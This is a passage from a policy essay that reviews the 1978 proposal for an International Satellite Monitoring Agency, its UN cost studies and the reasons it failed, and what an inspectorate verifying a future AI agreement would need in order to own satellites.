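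### The International Satellite Monitoring Agency

An inspectorate with its own satellites would not need to buy images. French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed such a body, an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, to the UN General Assembly on 25 May 1978. The agency would check compliance with disarmament agreements and monitor crises on behalf of all states. The French Government (1978) argued in a memorandum that observation satellites, particularly military ones, were already very precise.

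The agency would have grown in three stages. It would first interpret images from countries that had satellites, then receive images directly at its own ground stations, and finally launch satellites itself.

A group of government experts examined the plan. Their preliminary report, the United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979), found that the agency would need two kinds of images. Images with a resolution of 3 to 5 m would reveal large weapons and facilities, and images of about 0.5 m would show most weapons well enough to describe them fairly accurately. Only a few national systems could take the sharper images then, but anyone can now try to buy them from Vantor or Airbus. The experts also warned that satellites alone could not fully verify some treaties, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

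The full report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), is 120 pages long. Dorn summarises its cost estimates, and the table also gives them in 2026 prices, assuming that American consumer prices have risen about fourfold since 1980.

| Stage | Cost in 1980 prices | Rough cost in 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| A centre to interpret images | $8 million, then $25–30 million a year, plus any images it had to buy | $32 million, then $100–120 million a year |
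| Ten ground stations | $60–80 million, plus running costs | $240–320 million |
| Three satellites | about $1 billion | about $4 billion |

The experts concluded that the agency was feasible, that international law did not forbid it, and that even the most expensive version would cost well under 1% of what the world spent on arms each year.

### Why the agency failed

Most governments liked the idea. In December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0, with 18 abstentions, to study it. Of the 38 governments that sent the UN their views, only the United States and Cuba disapproved, according to Dorn, who supported the agency. But the abstentions came from the United States and the Soviet bloc, which between them had most of the world's spy satellites. In 1982 the Soviet Union voted against the proposal. The following year the Secretary-General reported that the Assembly would have to decide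 how to create the agency, but the Assembly never made that decision.

The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that the members would struggle to agree on how to make decisions and who could see the images, and that analysts often needed information from other sources to interpret them. It also said that the states in an agreement could check each other more effectively on their own. The Soviet Union objected that the agency would monitor countries without any link to actual disarmament.

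The Soviet objection would not apply to a body that checked compliance with one particular AI agreement, but the American point about decisions would still apply, because members could argue over which sites the body photographed.

The United States also had a motive it did not mention in its reply. Stansfield Turner, who headed the CIA at the time, later wrote that "we wanted exclusive control over the data". By 1985 he thought this had been a mistake, because several other countries were building their own satellites.

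The plan was also flawed because its first stage relied on images from the two countries that least wanted the agency to exist. An agency could now begin with commercial and free images. *Verification Systems from Outer Space* (Hashimoto, 1994) had already proposed reviving the agency with civil as well as military satellites.

### The EU Satellite Centre

Europe built something close to the first stage. The European Union Satellite Centre (SatCen), an EU agency at Torrejón in Spain, turns satellite images into maps and reports. In 2025 it delivered a record 6,384 products to EU member states and institutions. SatCen says that nearly 22% of its 2024 output supported EU missions abroad, up from 4% in 2019, and another 18% went to the border agency Frontex.

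The centre is evidence that a large group of states can share an interpretation service and agree on who receives its work, which the United States had doubted in 1979. But these states are close partners, and the centre mostly examines places outside their territory. It does not inspect its own members, so it has never had to publish something that one of them wanted to hide.

The inspectorate also has no satellites of its own and relies on images from companies and governments. The journalist Peter de Selding reported in September 2024 that European governments' reliance on commercial images had become a worry. By February 2025 the European Commission was moving towards an Earth-observation service for governments. A small inspectorate has more reason to be uneasy about depending on commercial sellers than the European Union's 27 rich countries do.

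### What its own satellites would cost now

Satellites have become much cheaper since 1980. The Emirati company Marlan Space plans to spend $1 billion on 50 satellites, or $20 million each. At that price, three would cost $60 million, whereas the UN's estimate was roughly $4 billion in 2026 prices.

The real gap is probably smaller. Marlan is buying in bulk, and satellites sharp enough to count cooling fans may cost more than Marlan's. Suppose the inspectorate paid five times as much, or $300 million for three satellites that lasted ten years. If they took monthly images of 99 sites, each image would cost about $25,000 before operating costs, compared with around $300 for a commercial image.

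An inspectorate would therefore buy satellites for independence, not to save money. It would probably still buy most of its images and use its own satellites when sellers refused to supply them. It could also pay a company to build a satellite and hand over control, as Planet has agreed to do for Japan, Germany and Sweden. The company's government would have to approve the handover.

### States that the owner of a satellite would still need

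Owning satellites would reduce the inspectorate's dependence on states but not end it. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, an international organisation shares responsibility for its space activities with its member states. The treaty does not require such an organisation to hold the kind of licence a company needs, but national laws might. American, French and German rules can apply to satellites controlled from those countries. The inspectorate would therefore need an exemption from the country that hosted its control centre, and should get it in the same agreement that protects its offices and staff.

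It would also need a country to build the satellites and permit their export, and a country, possibly the same one, to launch them. The United States, China, India, Japan and France, which hosts Europe's main launch site in French Guiana, could all do both. India might be the best choice for an agreement between the United States and China, because it has its own rockets and is allied with neither. But it competes with China and will have its own data centres to protect. A government would also have to register the satellites' radio frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates them.

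Ground stations are a more lasting weakness, because the host country can shut one down at any time. Imaging satellites usually pass close to the poles on every orbit, so stations in the far north, such as those on Norway's Svalbard islands, can receive images most often. But Norway is an American ally and, as with sellers, several stations in allied countries could all close for the same reason. The inspectorate would therefore want a second station somewhere like Chile or South Africa. If only one station stayed open, images would still arrive, but later.

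If the inspectorate owned a satellite, the launching state could refuse only before launch, whereas a licensing state can interfere with every image a company sells. But satellites wear out, often within ten years. Each replacement would require money from the inspectorate's members and permission to launch, so a state that disliked its findings would have another chance to refuse.
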